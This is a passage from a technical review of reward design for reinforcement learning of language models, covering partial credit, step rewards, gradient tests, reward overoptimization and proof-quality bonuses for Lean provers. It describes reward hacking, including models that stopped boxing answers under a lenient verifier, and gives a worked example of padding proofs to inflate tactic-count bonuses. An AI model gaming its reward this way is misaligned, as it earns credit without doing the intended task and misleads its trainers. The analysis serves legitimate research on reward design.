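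| Starting probability of the best output | Pull of the best | Pull of the mediocre | Average pull | Best output's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.135 | falls |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.125 | falls |
| 15% | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.119 | barely rises |

In the simulation, the model put nearly all its probability on the mediocre output and then stalled. The stall lasted longer when the best output was rarer at the start. When the mediocre output has 99% of the probability and the best output has 1%, the average reward is 0.802. The best output's advantage is then only about 0.2 and its pull is 0.002, which is 1/200 of the mediocre output's pull at the start of the 5% run.

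Shang and colleagues then changed the mediocre output's reward from 0.8 to −1, the same as for a bad output. In the 5% case, the best output's pull becomes 0.095 and the average pull becomes slightly negative, so the best output gains probability from the first step. The model therefore reaches the best output sooner, even though the reward is less accurate. They found the same pattern when the model learned from sampled outputs instead of exact gradients.

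In the 5% case, the reward variance at the start is 0.82 with the accurate reward and 0.19 with the altered one, so a designer who looked only at variance would wrongly choose the accurate reward. Its variance collapses later, once the model writes almost only the mediocre output.

### What the theorem proves

Theorem 1 in Shang and colleagues' paper generalizes this. Suppose that one output is best, one is mediocre and the rest are bad, and that the model starts out far more likely to write the mediocre output than the best one. Training on the true reward then takes longer to get close to the best possible true reward than training on a reward that gives the mediocre output the lowest score. The extra time can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start.

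The proof assumes a linear softmax policy, in which each output has a fixed list of numbers, called features, and its logit is a weighted sum of them. It also assumes a single prompt, exact gradients, infinitely small steps, and features that make each output's logit independent of the others.

The detailed conditions are much narrower than the short statement suggests. They require the mediocre output to start with a probability of nearly 90% or more. With rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, they also require the best output to start with a probability below about one in a million. Training still stalls in the simulations, which fall well outside these limits, so the effect also occurs in cases the proof doesn't cover.

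The guaranteed slowdown is also modest in relative terms. If the best output starts with probability π*, training time is at least a constant times π*^(−14/13) with the true reward and at most another constant times π*^(−1) with the altered reward. If the best output were a million times rarer, the ratio of these two bounds would grow only about threefold, though the real ratio could grow faster.

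The assumption of exact gradients matters most for the choice between partial credit and a binary reward. An exact gradient includes every possible output, even a correct one with a probability of one in a million. A group of 16 samples would almost never include that output, and without a correct sample a binary reward produces no update. The theorem therefore shows the disadvantage of partial credit in a setting where the sparsity of a binary reward is never a problem.

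The outputs' features also matter. If raising the logit of the mediocre output lowers that of the best one, the delay is longer and the model may never reach the best output. If the two outputs share features, learning one also raises the logit of the other, and partial credit need not delay learning. Shang and colleagues show that when the outputs are very similar, the model may need partial credit to reach the best one at all. The effect of partial credit therefore depends on whether a partial success is an early version of a full one or a different approach that doesn't lead to one.

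### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

Shang and colleagues use this analysis to sort reward errors, meaning any difference between the reward used in training and the true one.

| Error in the reward | Effect on learning |
|---|---|
| A bad output earns more than the best one | Harmful: the model may learn the bad output |
| A bad but common output earns a middling reward | Harmful: the model may stall on it |
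| An output earns the wrong reward, but less than the model's starting average | Usually harmless, unless the output is the best one |
| An output that the model almost never writes earns the wrong reward | Harmless for a limited time |
| A mediocre but common output earns a low reward | Can be helpful: the model avoids stalling on it |

The time limit on rare outputs matters because the guarantee weakens exponentially as training goes on. A flaw that only rare outputs exploit may cause trouble in a long training run even if it has no effect in a short one.

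Shang and colleagues tested some of these categories on reward models, which are neural networks that score answers in place of a human judge. Researchers usually grade a reward model by its ranking accuracy, or how often it ranks a better answer above a worse one. Training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with a reward model of 82.8% accuracy lowered the quality of its answers by 1.9 points, as scored by a separate reward model. Training it with a reward model of 77.8% accuracy raised the quality by 0.4 points.

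When Shang and colleagues stopped counting ranking errors in which the worse answers scored below the model's average, accuracy usually predicted results better. This supports the idea that such errors are harmless, but the correlation between accuracy and results stayed below 0.4. Giving less weight to improbable answers did not consistently help.

### Two constraints, half a point each

The most direct test of partial credit used writing instructions. Shang and colleagues took 4,000 ordinary prompts and added the same two constraints to each. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO for 1,000 steps, with 96 outputs per prompt. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint satisfied, and the other gave 1 for satisfying both and 0 otherwise.

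In one dataset, the response had to start with a verb, and each word had to start with the next letter of the alphabet. At the start of training, the model satisfied one constraint far more often than the other. It learned only the easier one with partial credit but could learn both with the binary reward. In another dataset, the response had to contain exactly 13 numbers and put each word on a new line. The model initially satisfied these two constraints at similar rates, and both rewards worked. Llama and OLMo models of 3 and 1 billion parameters showed the same pattern with other constraints.

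The binary reward was unreliable, though. With unequal constraints, only about half of the runs learned both, and the rest learned neither. Rerunning with the same random seed could change the outcome, because GPU arithmetic is not perfectly repeatable. If a designer needs both constraints, a 50% chance of success is still better than a run that learns only the easier one, but it might not be if the easier constraint is useful on its own.

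The reward at the end of training also can't explain the stall by itself. Once every response satisfies the easier constraint, the rewards in a group are 0.5 and 1, and GRPO's normalisation turns them into exactly the same advantages as 0 and 1, so partial credit becomes a binary reward for the harder constraint. If the model still doesn't learn that constraint, it has probably almost stopped producing responses that satisfy it. Each training step used 1,536 responses, so a success that occurs once in 100,000 responses would appear about once every 65 steps.

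In two cases from Shang and colleagues' appendix, partial credit worked despite very unequal starting probabilities. In one, the response had to use every standard punctuation mark and mention at least seven names from a list. The model learned both constraints with either partial credit or a binary reward. In the other, the response had to start with a verb and print only the multiples of 7 while counting from 10 to 50. The model learned both constraints quickly with partial credit but learned neither with the binary reward.

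A likely reason is that partial credit also rewards responses that satisfy only the harder constraint. The model can then learn the multiple-of-7 constraint from responses that do not start with a verb, whereas a binary reward gives credit only to responses that do both. Scoring constraints separately loses this advantage if the model must satisfy the easier constraint before it can attempt the harder one.

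Shang and colleagues tried several pairs of constraints for each model and published ones that showed typical behaviour. Their results therefore show that partial credit can succeed or fail, but not how often each happens.

### Partial credit for code

For code, an obvious form of partial credit is the fraction of tests passed. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared it with a binary reward in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, using three models of 4 to 7 billion parameters. They trained with GRPO and RLOO, a similar algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table gives the share of test problems that the models solved in one attempt and in at least one of 16 attempts.

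| Model and algorithm | One attempt: binary | One attempt: partial | 16 attempts: binary | 16 attempts: partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

With GRPO, partial credit helped the DeepSeek model learn faster at first, but the advantage faded. Most of the single-attempt differences are too small to mean much. The results with 16 attempts are stronger evidence, because partial credit did worse in all four comparisons.

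To find out why, Li and colleagues examined 392 problems for which every sampled program had failed at least one test. Applying one partial-credit update to an early version of the model hardly changed the probability of a known correct program. They then had DeepSeek-R1 sort the failed programs into those that needed a small fix and those that took a wrong approach. In 57.4% of problems, at least one program with a wrong approach had a positive advantage while one that needed a small fix had a negative advantage.

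In one problem, a program must compute the product of all the other entries at each position in a grid, modulo 12,345. A brute-force program that multiplied all the entries together and then divided passed 84% of the tests before the numbers grew too large and it ran out of time. A program with a more promising method failed every test because of a logical error. Scoring by the fraction of tests passed therefore favoured the wrong approach over one that was easier to repair.

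These labels depend on another model's judgement, and the measurement may have missed an increase in the probability of correct programs that differ from the reference. Still, the result fits Shang and colleagues' point that partial credit helps little when the best-scoring failures share few features with a full solution. *Beyond Binary* (2026) likewise found that scoring each turn of a coding session solely by the raw fraction of tests passed did worse than rewarding only the final outcome. Partial credit helped there only after the designers adjusted it for the difficulty and distribution of the tests.

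Partial credit works better as a short first stage. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming puzzles that it rarely solved at first. The model received credit for each test passed for 100 steps, then a binary reward. It improved faster and more steadily than with a binary reward throughout. Li and colleagues found no clear gain from a similar switch. But their DeepSeek model solved 77% of its training problems at least once after training on a binary reward alone, so partial credit was less necessary. A short first stage also leaves less time for the model to settle on partial solutions.

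### Tidy but incomplete proofs

None of these experiments involved formal proofs, but the theory suggests that a composite reward is dangerous when many of the model's attempts are proofs that look tidy but are incomplete.

Suppose a model writes a tidy but incomplete proof 60% of the time and a tidy, complete one 2% of the time. The other 38% is spread thinly over many messy failures. With an additive reward and λ = 0.5, a tidy proof gets 0.45 for quality and a messy one gets 0.05.

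| Output | Probability | Additive reward | Pull, additive | Gated reward | Pull, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy, incomplete | 60% | 0.45 | 0.079 | 0 | −0.017 |
| Tidy, complete | 2% | 1.45 | 0.023 | 1.45 | 0.028 |
| Messy failures | 38% in total | 0.05 | close to 0 | 0 | close to 0 |

Under the additive reward, the average pull is about 0.048, so the complete proof loses probability even though its reward is more than three times that of the incomplete proof. Under the gated reward, the incomplete proof gets no reward and the complete proof gains probability immediately.

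Gating removes this trap, but another remains among complete proofs. If a long correct proof is common and a short one is rare, the model may settle on the long proof and take a long time to find the short one. This delays the gain in quality but doesn't put correctness at risk. Giving the long proof no reward would avoid the delay, but a correct proof would then earn no more than a failure, as happens with an over-budget answer in *HMPO*.

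A gate also can't help a model that never completes a proof. For such a model, Verma suggests rewarding progress that a program can verify. If a theorem needs three lemmas, for example, the model could get credit for each one that Lean accepts. This is easier to defend than credit for tidiness, because a proof of two lemmas may share most of its steps with a complete proof. It could still be misleading if the model proves two easy lemmas in nearly every attempt and the theorem depends mainly on the third.

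### What a designer can measure first

Before choosing a reward, a designer can sample the starting model on the training problems and count how often it fully succeeds on each problem and how often it earns only partial credit. If the reward has several parts, each part needs its own count. These counts can then guide the choice of reward.

| What the starting model produces | Reasonable first choice |
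|---|---|
| Full successes in most groups | A binary reward |
| Rare full successes and far more partial ones | A binary reward with larger groups or easier problems, or a short stage of partial credit |
| Partial successes but no full ones | Partial credit first, then a binary reward |
| Neither | Easier problems or training on worked solutions |

The second row is the riskiest because both the stall Shang and colleagues describe and the sparsity Verma describes can occur there. One way to avoid partial credit is to change where the model starts. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) notes that a binary reward is most informative when about half of the attempts succeed. Its method lets the model continue from part of an earlier attempt, chosen to bring the success rate closer to 50%, and trains only on the new part. It takes these starting points from groups with mixed results, so it needs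 at least one success in eight attempts.

In the last row, rewarding individual steps may not help either, even though it takes more computation. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) points out that some of these methods score a step by whether attempts continuing from it succeed, so they also give no signal when every continuation fails.

The counts need enough samples to distinguish rare successes from none. If 16 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be 17%. It takes about 300 failures in a row to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. Shang and colleagues' appendix shows that unequal starting rates don't always cause a stall, so where full successes are rare, a few short runs with each reward are a better guide than the counts alone. A binary reward needs several runs because it may succeed in only half of them.

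## Can a well-aimed gradient still make the model worse?

A reward can also give partial credit to individual steps of an output, whereas ordinary GRPO rewards or penalises all the steps alike. In November 2026, Vikash Singh and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University tested a reward for single steps in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* The reward's updates agreed closely with an estimate of the direction that raises accuracy, but at a high weight the reward lowered the model's accuracy by 12.4 percentage points.

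### Scoring a step by sampling from it

The method cuts each output into six segments at fixed positions. From each cut, the current model writes several new endings, and the verifier checks them. The share of correct endings estimates the chance of success from that point, and a segment's credit is the change in that chance from its start to its end. This is called a Monte Carlo reward because it relies on random sampling to make the estimate.

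Suppose a wrong solution has estimated chances of 0.75, 0.75, 0.25, 0.25 and 0 at the five cuts. The method starts from an assumed chance of 0.5, and the final value is 0 because the answer is wrong. The six segments therefore get rewards of +0.25, 0, −0.5, 0, −0.25 and 0. The third segment, which probably contains the main mistake, gets the largest penalty.

The credits add up to the final result minus 0.5, because the intermediate values cancel as they do in potential-based shaping. If the sampled endings can run to full length, the credit's average contribution to the update is the gradient of the model's chance of success. So this term optimizes for the same thing as the correctness reward, unlike a brevity bonus.

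### Testing the direction before training

Vetting such a reward with a gradient test takes little compute. Singh and colleagues compared the step reward's update with a reference gradient of expected accuracy, estimated from separate endings. They removed the part of each that GRPO could have produced by reweighting whole outputs, since only the remainder is new, and then took the cosine between the two remainders.

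In four tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the cosine ranged from 0.66 to 0.97 and averaged 0.84. Shuffling the credits among the tokens of each output reduced it to about zero, so the agreement depended on which tokens received which credits. By the inner-product test, a term that agrees this well with the true gradient cannot reverse a small enough update, however heavily the term is weighted.

They then trained the model for 32 updates. Each update used eight outputs for each of eight problems from MATH. They centred the credits to sum to zero within each output, normalised them, and added them to the GRPO advantage with a weight α. Training on correctness alone raised accuracy by 5.6 points under greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most likely next token. The table compares the step reward with that baseline after the same number of updates.

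| Weight α | Credits divided by | Paired runs | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | largest value | 14 | −0.5 points |
| 0.5 | largest value | 14 | −0.4 points |
| 1 | largest value | 14 | −0.3 points |
| 2 | largest value | 6 | −6.5 points |
| 3 | largest value | 6 | −6.4 points |
| 4 | largest value | 6 | −10.5 points |
| 5 | standard deviation | 8 | −12.4 points |
| 0.5 | standard deviation | 5 | −0.4 points |
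| 3 | standard deviation | 5 | −14.0 points |

As noted earlier, runs with the three lowest weights matched training on correctness alone to within 3 points. At a weight of 5, the model finished 7.1 points below where it started. That run also used a different normalisation from the low-weight runs, so comparing them directly is unfair, but the weight mattered under both normalisations.

Singh and colleagues repeated the gradient test every four updates in two runs at a weight of 0.5 and two at a weight of 5. At the higher weight, the cosine stayed between 0.969 and 1.000 while accuracy on a fixed set of problems fell from 25% to 12%. Entropy rose from 0.21 to 0.58, compared with about 0.2 in the low-weight runs. The KL divergence from the starting model, which measures how far the output probabilities have moved, was about 30 times as large as in the low-weight runs. Answer length hardly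 differed.

### What the cosine leaves out

A cosine compares directions but not distances. Suppose accuracy depends on a single parameter, is highest when that parameter is 0, and falls with the square of the distance from 0. If the parameter starts at 1 and each update moves it towards 0 by 2.5 times its current distance, it lands on −1.5, then 2.25, then −3.375. Every update points towards the best value, so the cosine is always 1, but each update lands further from 0 and so lowers accuracy.

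For the same reason, multiplying a reward by ten doesn't change its cosine, so the test could not have distinguished the harmless weight of 0.5 from the harmful weight of 5, whatever caused the harm.

Overshooting alone may not be the full explanation. The training code capped the length of each gradient, and the optimiser, Adam, rescales each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradient, so multiplying the weight by ten doesn't make the step ten times larger. Adam can also change the update's direction, and the cosine describes the gradient before Adam acts on it. Still, the learning rate was high enough to degrade every method over longer runs, including training on correctness alone, and Singh and colleagues used a tenth of it in their later studies.

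Shuffled credits of the same size did less harm than the real ones. At a weight of 4, with the same normalisation, training with the real step reward finished 7.4 points below training with the shuffled version over five paired runs. Random pushes partly cancel from one update to the next, while consistent pushes move the model further. Once training is unstable, a well-aimed reward may therefore do more damage than a meaningless one.

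The gradient may also not have been well aimed. The reference came from the same procedure as the step reward, applied to a separate set of endings. A high cosine therefore rules out a lot of random error, but an error common to both would not lower it. The token limit may have caused such an error, because each ending could have at most 200 tokens, while a full answer could have 380. An early part of a sound but long solution would then score badly because no ending had room to finish. Answer lengths barely changed, so there is no sign that the model learned to exploit this, but the limit could have distorted the credits in other ways.

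The later studies removed this limit, lowered the learning rate, and added the credits without centring them. In those studies, the step reward finished 1.5 points ahead of ordinary GRPO after the same number of updates. So the 12.4-point loss is good evidence that a high cosine doesn't guarantee improvement, but weak evidence that step rewards are harmful in general.

### Overfitting, misalignment and hacking

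Reward overfitting means that the training reward keeps rising while performance on the real aim stalls or falls. Unlike a misaligned gradient, which is a property of a single update, it describes the course of a training run. It also differs from reward hacking, which concerns how the model earns its reward. A model that hacks its reward will often overfit it, but a model can also overfit without using any trick that a reader could find in its outputs.

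The high-weight runs fit this definition only in part. Accuracy fell while training continued to follow the step reward, and Singh and colleagues call the rise in entropy and KL "consistent with over-optimizing it". But centred credits sum to zero in every output, so the total reward could not have risen as accuracy fell. Optimising a reward also tends to concentrate a model on fewer outputs, which lowers entropy, but here entropy nearly tripled. This pattern looks like general damage at least as much as overfitting.

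The same studies had another problem that was close to reward hacking. The default verifier looked for a boxed answer, the usual format for these problems, but accepted the last number in the response if there was no box. In some runs, the model gradually stopped boxing its answers. In 49 of 408 evaluations in the worst-affected study, accuracy was more than 10 points higher under this verifier than under a strict one that accepts only boxed answers. This happened with and without changes to GRPO, mostly in long or fast training.

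A length term seems to have made the drift worse. When Singh and colleagues rewarded correct answers for being shorter than the others in their group, two of three runs with a 4-billion-parameter model stopped boxing their answers. Those two runs scored 16.5% and 7.7% under the strict verifier but still scored high under the lenient one. Whether this counts as hacking depends on the aim. The answers were often right, so a user who wants only the right number loses little, but a program that reads the box gets no answer. Training with the strict verifier removed the drift in all 2,196 evaluations of the retrained runs and did not lower accuracy.

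### Over-optimising a learned reward

Over-optimising a reward is an older concern with learned reward models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

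The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two simple curves fit the gold score R:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α and β are fitted constants, unrelated to the weights above. The first curve is for best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. It peaks at d = α/(2β). The second curve is for reinforcement learning and peaks where log d = α/β − 1. Larger proxies and more training labels gave better gold scores. A penalty on KL divergence had the same effect as stopping early, since the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

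Later work found the same pattern without a separate reward model. Some methods train a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning curve to these methods' results, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

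Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far the available data allow a proxy to be pushed. In their model, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where M is the number of labelled comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds log M, moving further from the starting model brings no more gain and risks over-optimisation. The logarithm makes extra data a slow remedy. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

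These limits don't apply to an exact verifier such as Lean, but they would apply to a learned readability score. A composite reward could then make the model worse just because correctness takes longer to learn, and training continues past the point where optimizing the readability score helps.

The decline that Gao and colleagues measured also differs from the one in the high-weight runs. Small updates that lower the gold score must have a negative inner product with that score's gradient, so a model past the peak is receiving misaligned updates. A fixed proxy can become misaligned in this way as the model moves away from the answers the proxy was trained on. The Monte-Carlo reward samples new endings from the current model at every update, which may be why its cosine stayed high.

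Singh and colleagues also tried a learned step reward, a 7-billion-parameter model that scores each step of a solution. In a pilot with three runs, accuracy fell to 4.3%, compared with 40.8% for ordinary GRPO. With the correctness reward added, accuracy was still only 4.0%.

### The price of a better direction

Most of the paper concerns how much compute the methods use. The later studies consist of 1,668 runs on six models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, four of which were trained with the step reward. Singh and colleagues recorded their hypotheses and main comparisons before each study, but in their own files rather than a public registry. They gave competing methods the same budget and counted every token generated in training, including the endings that the step reward samples and then discards.

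With four endings per cut, endings made up 91% of all tokens. The same 12.25 million tokens were enough for 584 updates of ordinary GRPO but only 50 with the step reward, which finished 14.3 points behind. At equal training time, the gap narrowed to 7.8 points, because sampling an ending takes less computing time than training on an output. With one ending per cut, the step reward trailed by 6.8 points at equal tokens and 2.2 at equal training time.

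Those equal-time comparisons stop when the faster method has used up its tokens. Another study tested four versions of the step reward, training with each for as long as ordinary GRPO needed to use its full budget. None did better than GRPO. The two closest trailed by 1.1 points, though one of those gaps could be due to chance. Step rewards that need no sampled endings, such as those that score each tactic with Lean, would take much less computation.

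A second gradient test takes noise and cost into account. Let u be a method's update and h the gradient of expected accuracy. If accuracy curves by at most L, a step of size η gains on average at least

$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}[u\cdot h] - \frac{L}{2}\,\eta^2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert u\rVert^2$$

With the best η, this is proportional to (𝔼[u · h])²/𝔼‖u‖², which Singh and colleagues call the update's efficiency. A noisy update has a large denominator, so its efficiency is low even if its average direction is perfect. With four endings per cut, the step reward is 1.56 times as efficient as GRPO per update but only 0.145 times as efficient per token.

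The test ranked the versions with one, two and four endings correctly, but it overestimated the gains from all five rewards checked by 0.8 to 1.8 points. One reward that takes less compute, which predicts the chance of success from the model's internal activations, was expected to beat GRPO by 2.0 points on average but beat it by only 0.2. The calculation assumes the best step size for each update, whereas training uses a fixed learning rate and many steps. A gradient test can therefore help a designer discard a wasteful reward, but it can't confirm a gain of a point or two.

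Choosing better problems helped, unlike the step reward. Training mainly on problems with a predicted success rate of about 50% improved one model by 1.7 points and another by 0.8 at equal tokens, though four other models showed no clear gain on the same problems. The improvement came mostly from faster learning early in training, since ordinary GRPO with twice the initial learning rate came within half a point of it on both models that improved.

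### Rewarding resemblance to an expert's gradient

Gradients can also serve as the reward itself. In *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't*, Zheng, Su and colleagues propose Gradient-Aligned Reward, which favours correct solutions whose gradients resemble that of an expert's solution to the same problem. For each correct output, the method computes how the model's prediction error would change with the activations just before its last layer. It multiplies this gradient by the activations, averages over the tokens, and takes the cosine b with the same quantity for the expert solution. Apart from a penalty for bad formatting, a correct output then earns

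$$r = 1 + 0.5\,\max(0,\; b - \bar b)$$

where b̄ is the average cosine among the group's correct outputs. An incorrect output earns nothing.

The experiments used models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, trained for 400 steps, with ten runs per method. Single-attempt accuracy on four sets of competition problems was 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than with GRPO. On the 2026 AIME, the smaller model scored 8.5%, compared with 6.8% under GRPO. Three of those sets have only about 30 problems each, so the gains of 2.0 to 2.6 points on two larger or broader tests of general knowledge and science are more persuasive. The method added 8.3% to the training time.

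The cosine here compares a solution with an expert's solution, so it differs from the one in the gradient test and doesn't directly measure whether an update will raise accuracy. The November results therefore don't refute the method. It also uses few resources, which avoids the main drawback those results showed for step rewards. The average cosine rose from 0.10 to 0.42 during training, but the bonus rewards a higher cosine, so the rise shows only that the model learned to earn the bonus.

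Accuracy still depended on the weight, peaking at the middle setting of 0.5 and falling on either side. Rewarding resemblance without correctness left accuracy well below that of ordinary GRPO. In six problems with more than one standard solution, correct outputs that used the expert's method had an average cosine of 0.45, compared with 0.13 for those that used another. In a group split evenly between the two, the bonus would be only 0.08. But if every output in the group is correct, GRPO's division by the standard deviation turns that into advantages of +1 and −1, so training pushes the model away from a valid method as strongly as it would normally push it away from a wrong answer.

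Doubling the learning rate raised ordinary GRPO's score by 1.9 points on a 0.6-billion-parameter model but lowered it by about 3 points on another model. The 1.9-point gain is more than Gradient-Aligned Reward added on any of the competition sets. A comparison with a well-tuned GRPO baseline at equal training time would show how much of Gradient-Aligned Reward's improvement comes from the expert solutions.

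## What happened when proof-quality terms were added to theorem provers?

*Leanabell-Prover-V2* (Ji, Liu et al., 2025) tested three proof-quality terms in the reward of a 7-billion-parameter Lean prover. Compared with a reward for correctness alone, one term led the model to solve slightly more problems and the other two led it to solve slightly fewer, but all three differences are small enough to be due to chance. Other researchers had somewhat clearer results when they rewarded rare proofs, scored individual tactics, or trained a separate model to shorten proofs that Lean had already accepted.

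### Three bonuses for accepted proofs

The team, at the Chinese technology company Kuaishou, started from an existing prover, Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B, and trained it to revise its proofs using Lean. The model writes a proof, Lean checks it, and if there is an error, the model reads the error message and writes a corrected proof. The team trained it with DAPO on 3,800 theorems that it initially proved in one to four of eight attempts. Their standard reward depends mainly on whether Lean accepts the proof, with a smaller amount for correct formatting.

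The extended reward adds three gated terms:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_{\text{failed}} & \text{if Lean rejects the proof} \\ R_{\text{success}} + \lambda_1 T + \lambda_2 U + \lambda_3 S & \text{if Lean accepts it} \end{cases}$$

T is the number of tactics in the proof. U is the average "power" of those tactics, taken from a table that rates each tactic by how much work it automates. S measures how many of the open goals a tactic closes. For a tactic that starts with g_before goals and leaves g_after, it is

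$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{g_{\text{after}}}{g_{\text{before}}}\right)$$

A tactic scores 1 if it closes every goal and 0 if it closes none. Each experiment used one of the three terms with a weight of 1.

Ji and colleagues trained only on groups that contained both accepted and rejected proofs, so a bonus's weight could not cancel out, which happens when every proof in a group is correct.

### How a model could raise each bonus

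One of the team's own examples shows that these terms are easy to game. The theorem is that moving the line y = −3x + 5 down by 3 units gives y = −3x + 2. The proof has three tactics: `intro x` picks an arbitrary x, `rw [h]` substitutes the formula for the line, and `ring` does the algebra.

The padding that inflates a count of subproofs works here too. Suppose the model proves 1 = 1 five times at the start, using `have` to state the fact and `ring` to prove it, which adds ten tactics. Suppose too that the power table gives `intro` 0.1, `rw` 0.2, `have` 0.3 and `ring` 0.9. (These values are made up for the example.)

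| Term | Original proof | Padded proof |
|---|---|---|
| Tactic count, as printed | 3 | 13 |
| Average automation | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Goals closed, averaged over tactics | 0.33 | 0.46 |

The padding raises all three terms. The goals term rises because each trivial fact opens a new goal that `ring` closes at once. The paper gives the formula only for a single tactic, but adding the scores instead of averaging them would reward the padding even more, raising the total from 1 to 6. The substitution that makes the original proof work scores 0 because one goal is open both before and after it.

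Ji and colleagues write that fewer tactics often mean a more elegant proof, but their formula adds the tactic count to the reward, so proofs with more tactics score higher. If the training code subtracted the count instead, padding a proof would lower its reward, and the easiest way for the model to game the reward would be to use one powerful automated tactic for the whole proof. The code would also have needed to scale the count down. Otherwise, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, a correct proof of 20 tactics would score −19, and the model would have learned to fail.

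Gu and colleagues made a similar slip in *ProofOptimizer*, printing the reward for shortening a proof with its sign reversed. Their model's proofs became much shorter, so the intended sign is clear. Ji's team published no proof lengths for its experiment, so readers can't tell from the results which sign the training used.

Even if the model never pads its proofs, the automation term is a problem because it rewards replacing an explicit step with a stronger tactic. Gu's team lists unnecessarily strong automation among the faults of machine-written proofs. Under this term, the three-line proof of the algebra exercise would probably score higher than the long one that a student could learn from.

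### Two more problems, or three fewer

The table gives the share of the 244 problems in the miniF2F test set that each model solved within 32 attempts.

| Reward | Solved | Difference from correctness only |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.1% | 13 fewer |
| Correctness only | 68.4% | |
| With tactic count | 69.2% | 2 more |
| With automation | 68.0% | 1 fewer |
| With goals closed | 67.2% | 3 fewer |

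Ji and colleagues report a single score for each reward, with no margin of error. For similar provers in the same paper, scores on this test had a standard deviation of about half a percentage point, or slightly more than one problem. The difference between two such scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, and repeating the training would add more variation. None of the three results clearly shows an effect.

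Changes that had nothing to do with proof quality mattered as much or more. The model trained on correctness alone also reached 69.2% when it had two more chances to correct its proof. Without Lean's error messages, training with the same reward and algorithm reached only 65.5%, seven problems fewer. In another experiment, with a prover from DeepSeek, training collapsed when the team averaged the update over the tokens of each response, as GRPO does. It was stable when every token counted equally, regardless of response length. They think the averaging weakened the signal from long responses, which contained the most useful reasoning.

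The experiment is also weak evidence against quality terms because the results cover only the number of problems solved. A designer might accept solving three fewer problems if the proofs became much better. Ji's team kept the simple reward for its main models because that reward was sufficient for efficient training.

These scores are now mostly of historical interest. Later in 2025, Gu and colleagues found that Goedel-Prover-V2, a prover with 32 billion parameters, solved 90% of miniF2F in 64 attempts, but 80% with a newer version of Lean's library. The library change affected the score more than ten times as much as the tactic-count term did, so small differences between papers mean very little.

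### A bonus for rare proofs

The unlikeliness reward, which is larger for correct proofs that the model rarely writes, had a larger effect. He and colleagues designed it after finding that ordinary GRPO usually reinforced common correct proofs and almost never the rarest. They trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek prover with GRPO and ranked the 32 attempts at each of the first 800 theorems from most to least likely. They then checked which correct proofs had become more likely by the end of training.

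This matters when a user can make many attempts. A model that proves a theorem with probability p succeeds at least once in N attempts with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

Suppose training raises p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, by a relative 20%. If p starts at 1/2, the chance of at least one success in 512 attempts was already practically 100% before training. If p starts at 1/512, that chance rises from 63% to 70%, although p itself rises by only 0.04 percentage points. In the experiments, ordinary GRPO improved results for up to 16 attempts but did worse than the untrained model when both had hundreds of attempts.

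He's team then trained on 9,600 theorems, going through them once, and counted how many the model solved along the way.

| Training | Theorems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 7,707 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 7,860 |
| Two optimisation passes over each batch | 8,008 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 8,023 |
| Unlikeliness reward and two passes | 8,065 |

The unlikeliness reward roughly doubled the gain from training. A second optimisation pass did nearly as well without changing the reward, but it doubled the time each update took. It apparently helped because the limit on probability changes stops updates to the common proofs early, so the rest of the update goes to the rare ones. The last three rows used a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model. In a separate test, that penalty prevented the decline at large numbers of attempts but brought little improvement by itself.

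The unlikeliness reward slightly lowered the success rate for one or two attempts, as expected from a term that discounts the model's most reliable proofs. Correctness doesn't always determine the direction of each proof's update, although He et al. say it does. If 30 of 32 attempts are correct, the average reward is about 0.82, while the most likely proof earns 0.75. About nine of the correct proofs then earn less than the average, so their advantage is negative. That may be useful, since the term is meant to stop a few proofs from crowding out the others.

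The improvement on miniF2F was small. After training on a larger set of 11,000 theorems, the model solved 48.8% with 32 attempts per theorem, up from 47.1% before training but below the 49.2% solved by DeepSeek's own version trained with reinforcement learning. On held-out theorems similar to the training set, it solved 88.8% with 128 attempts per theorem, compared with 87.5% for DeepSeek's version.

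### Scoring each tactic with Lean

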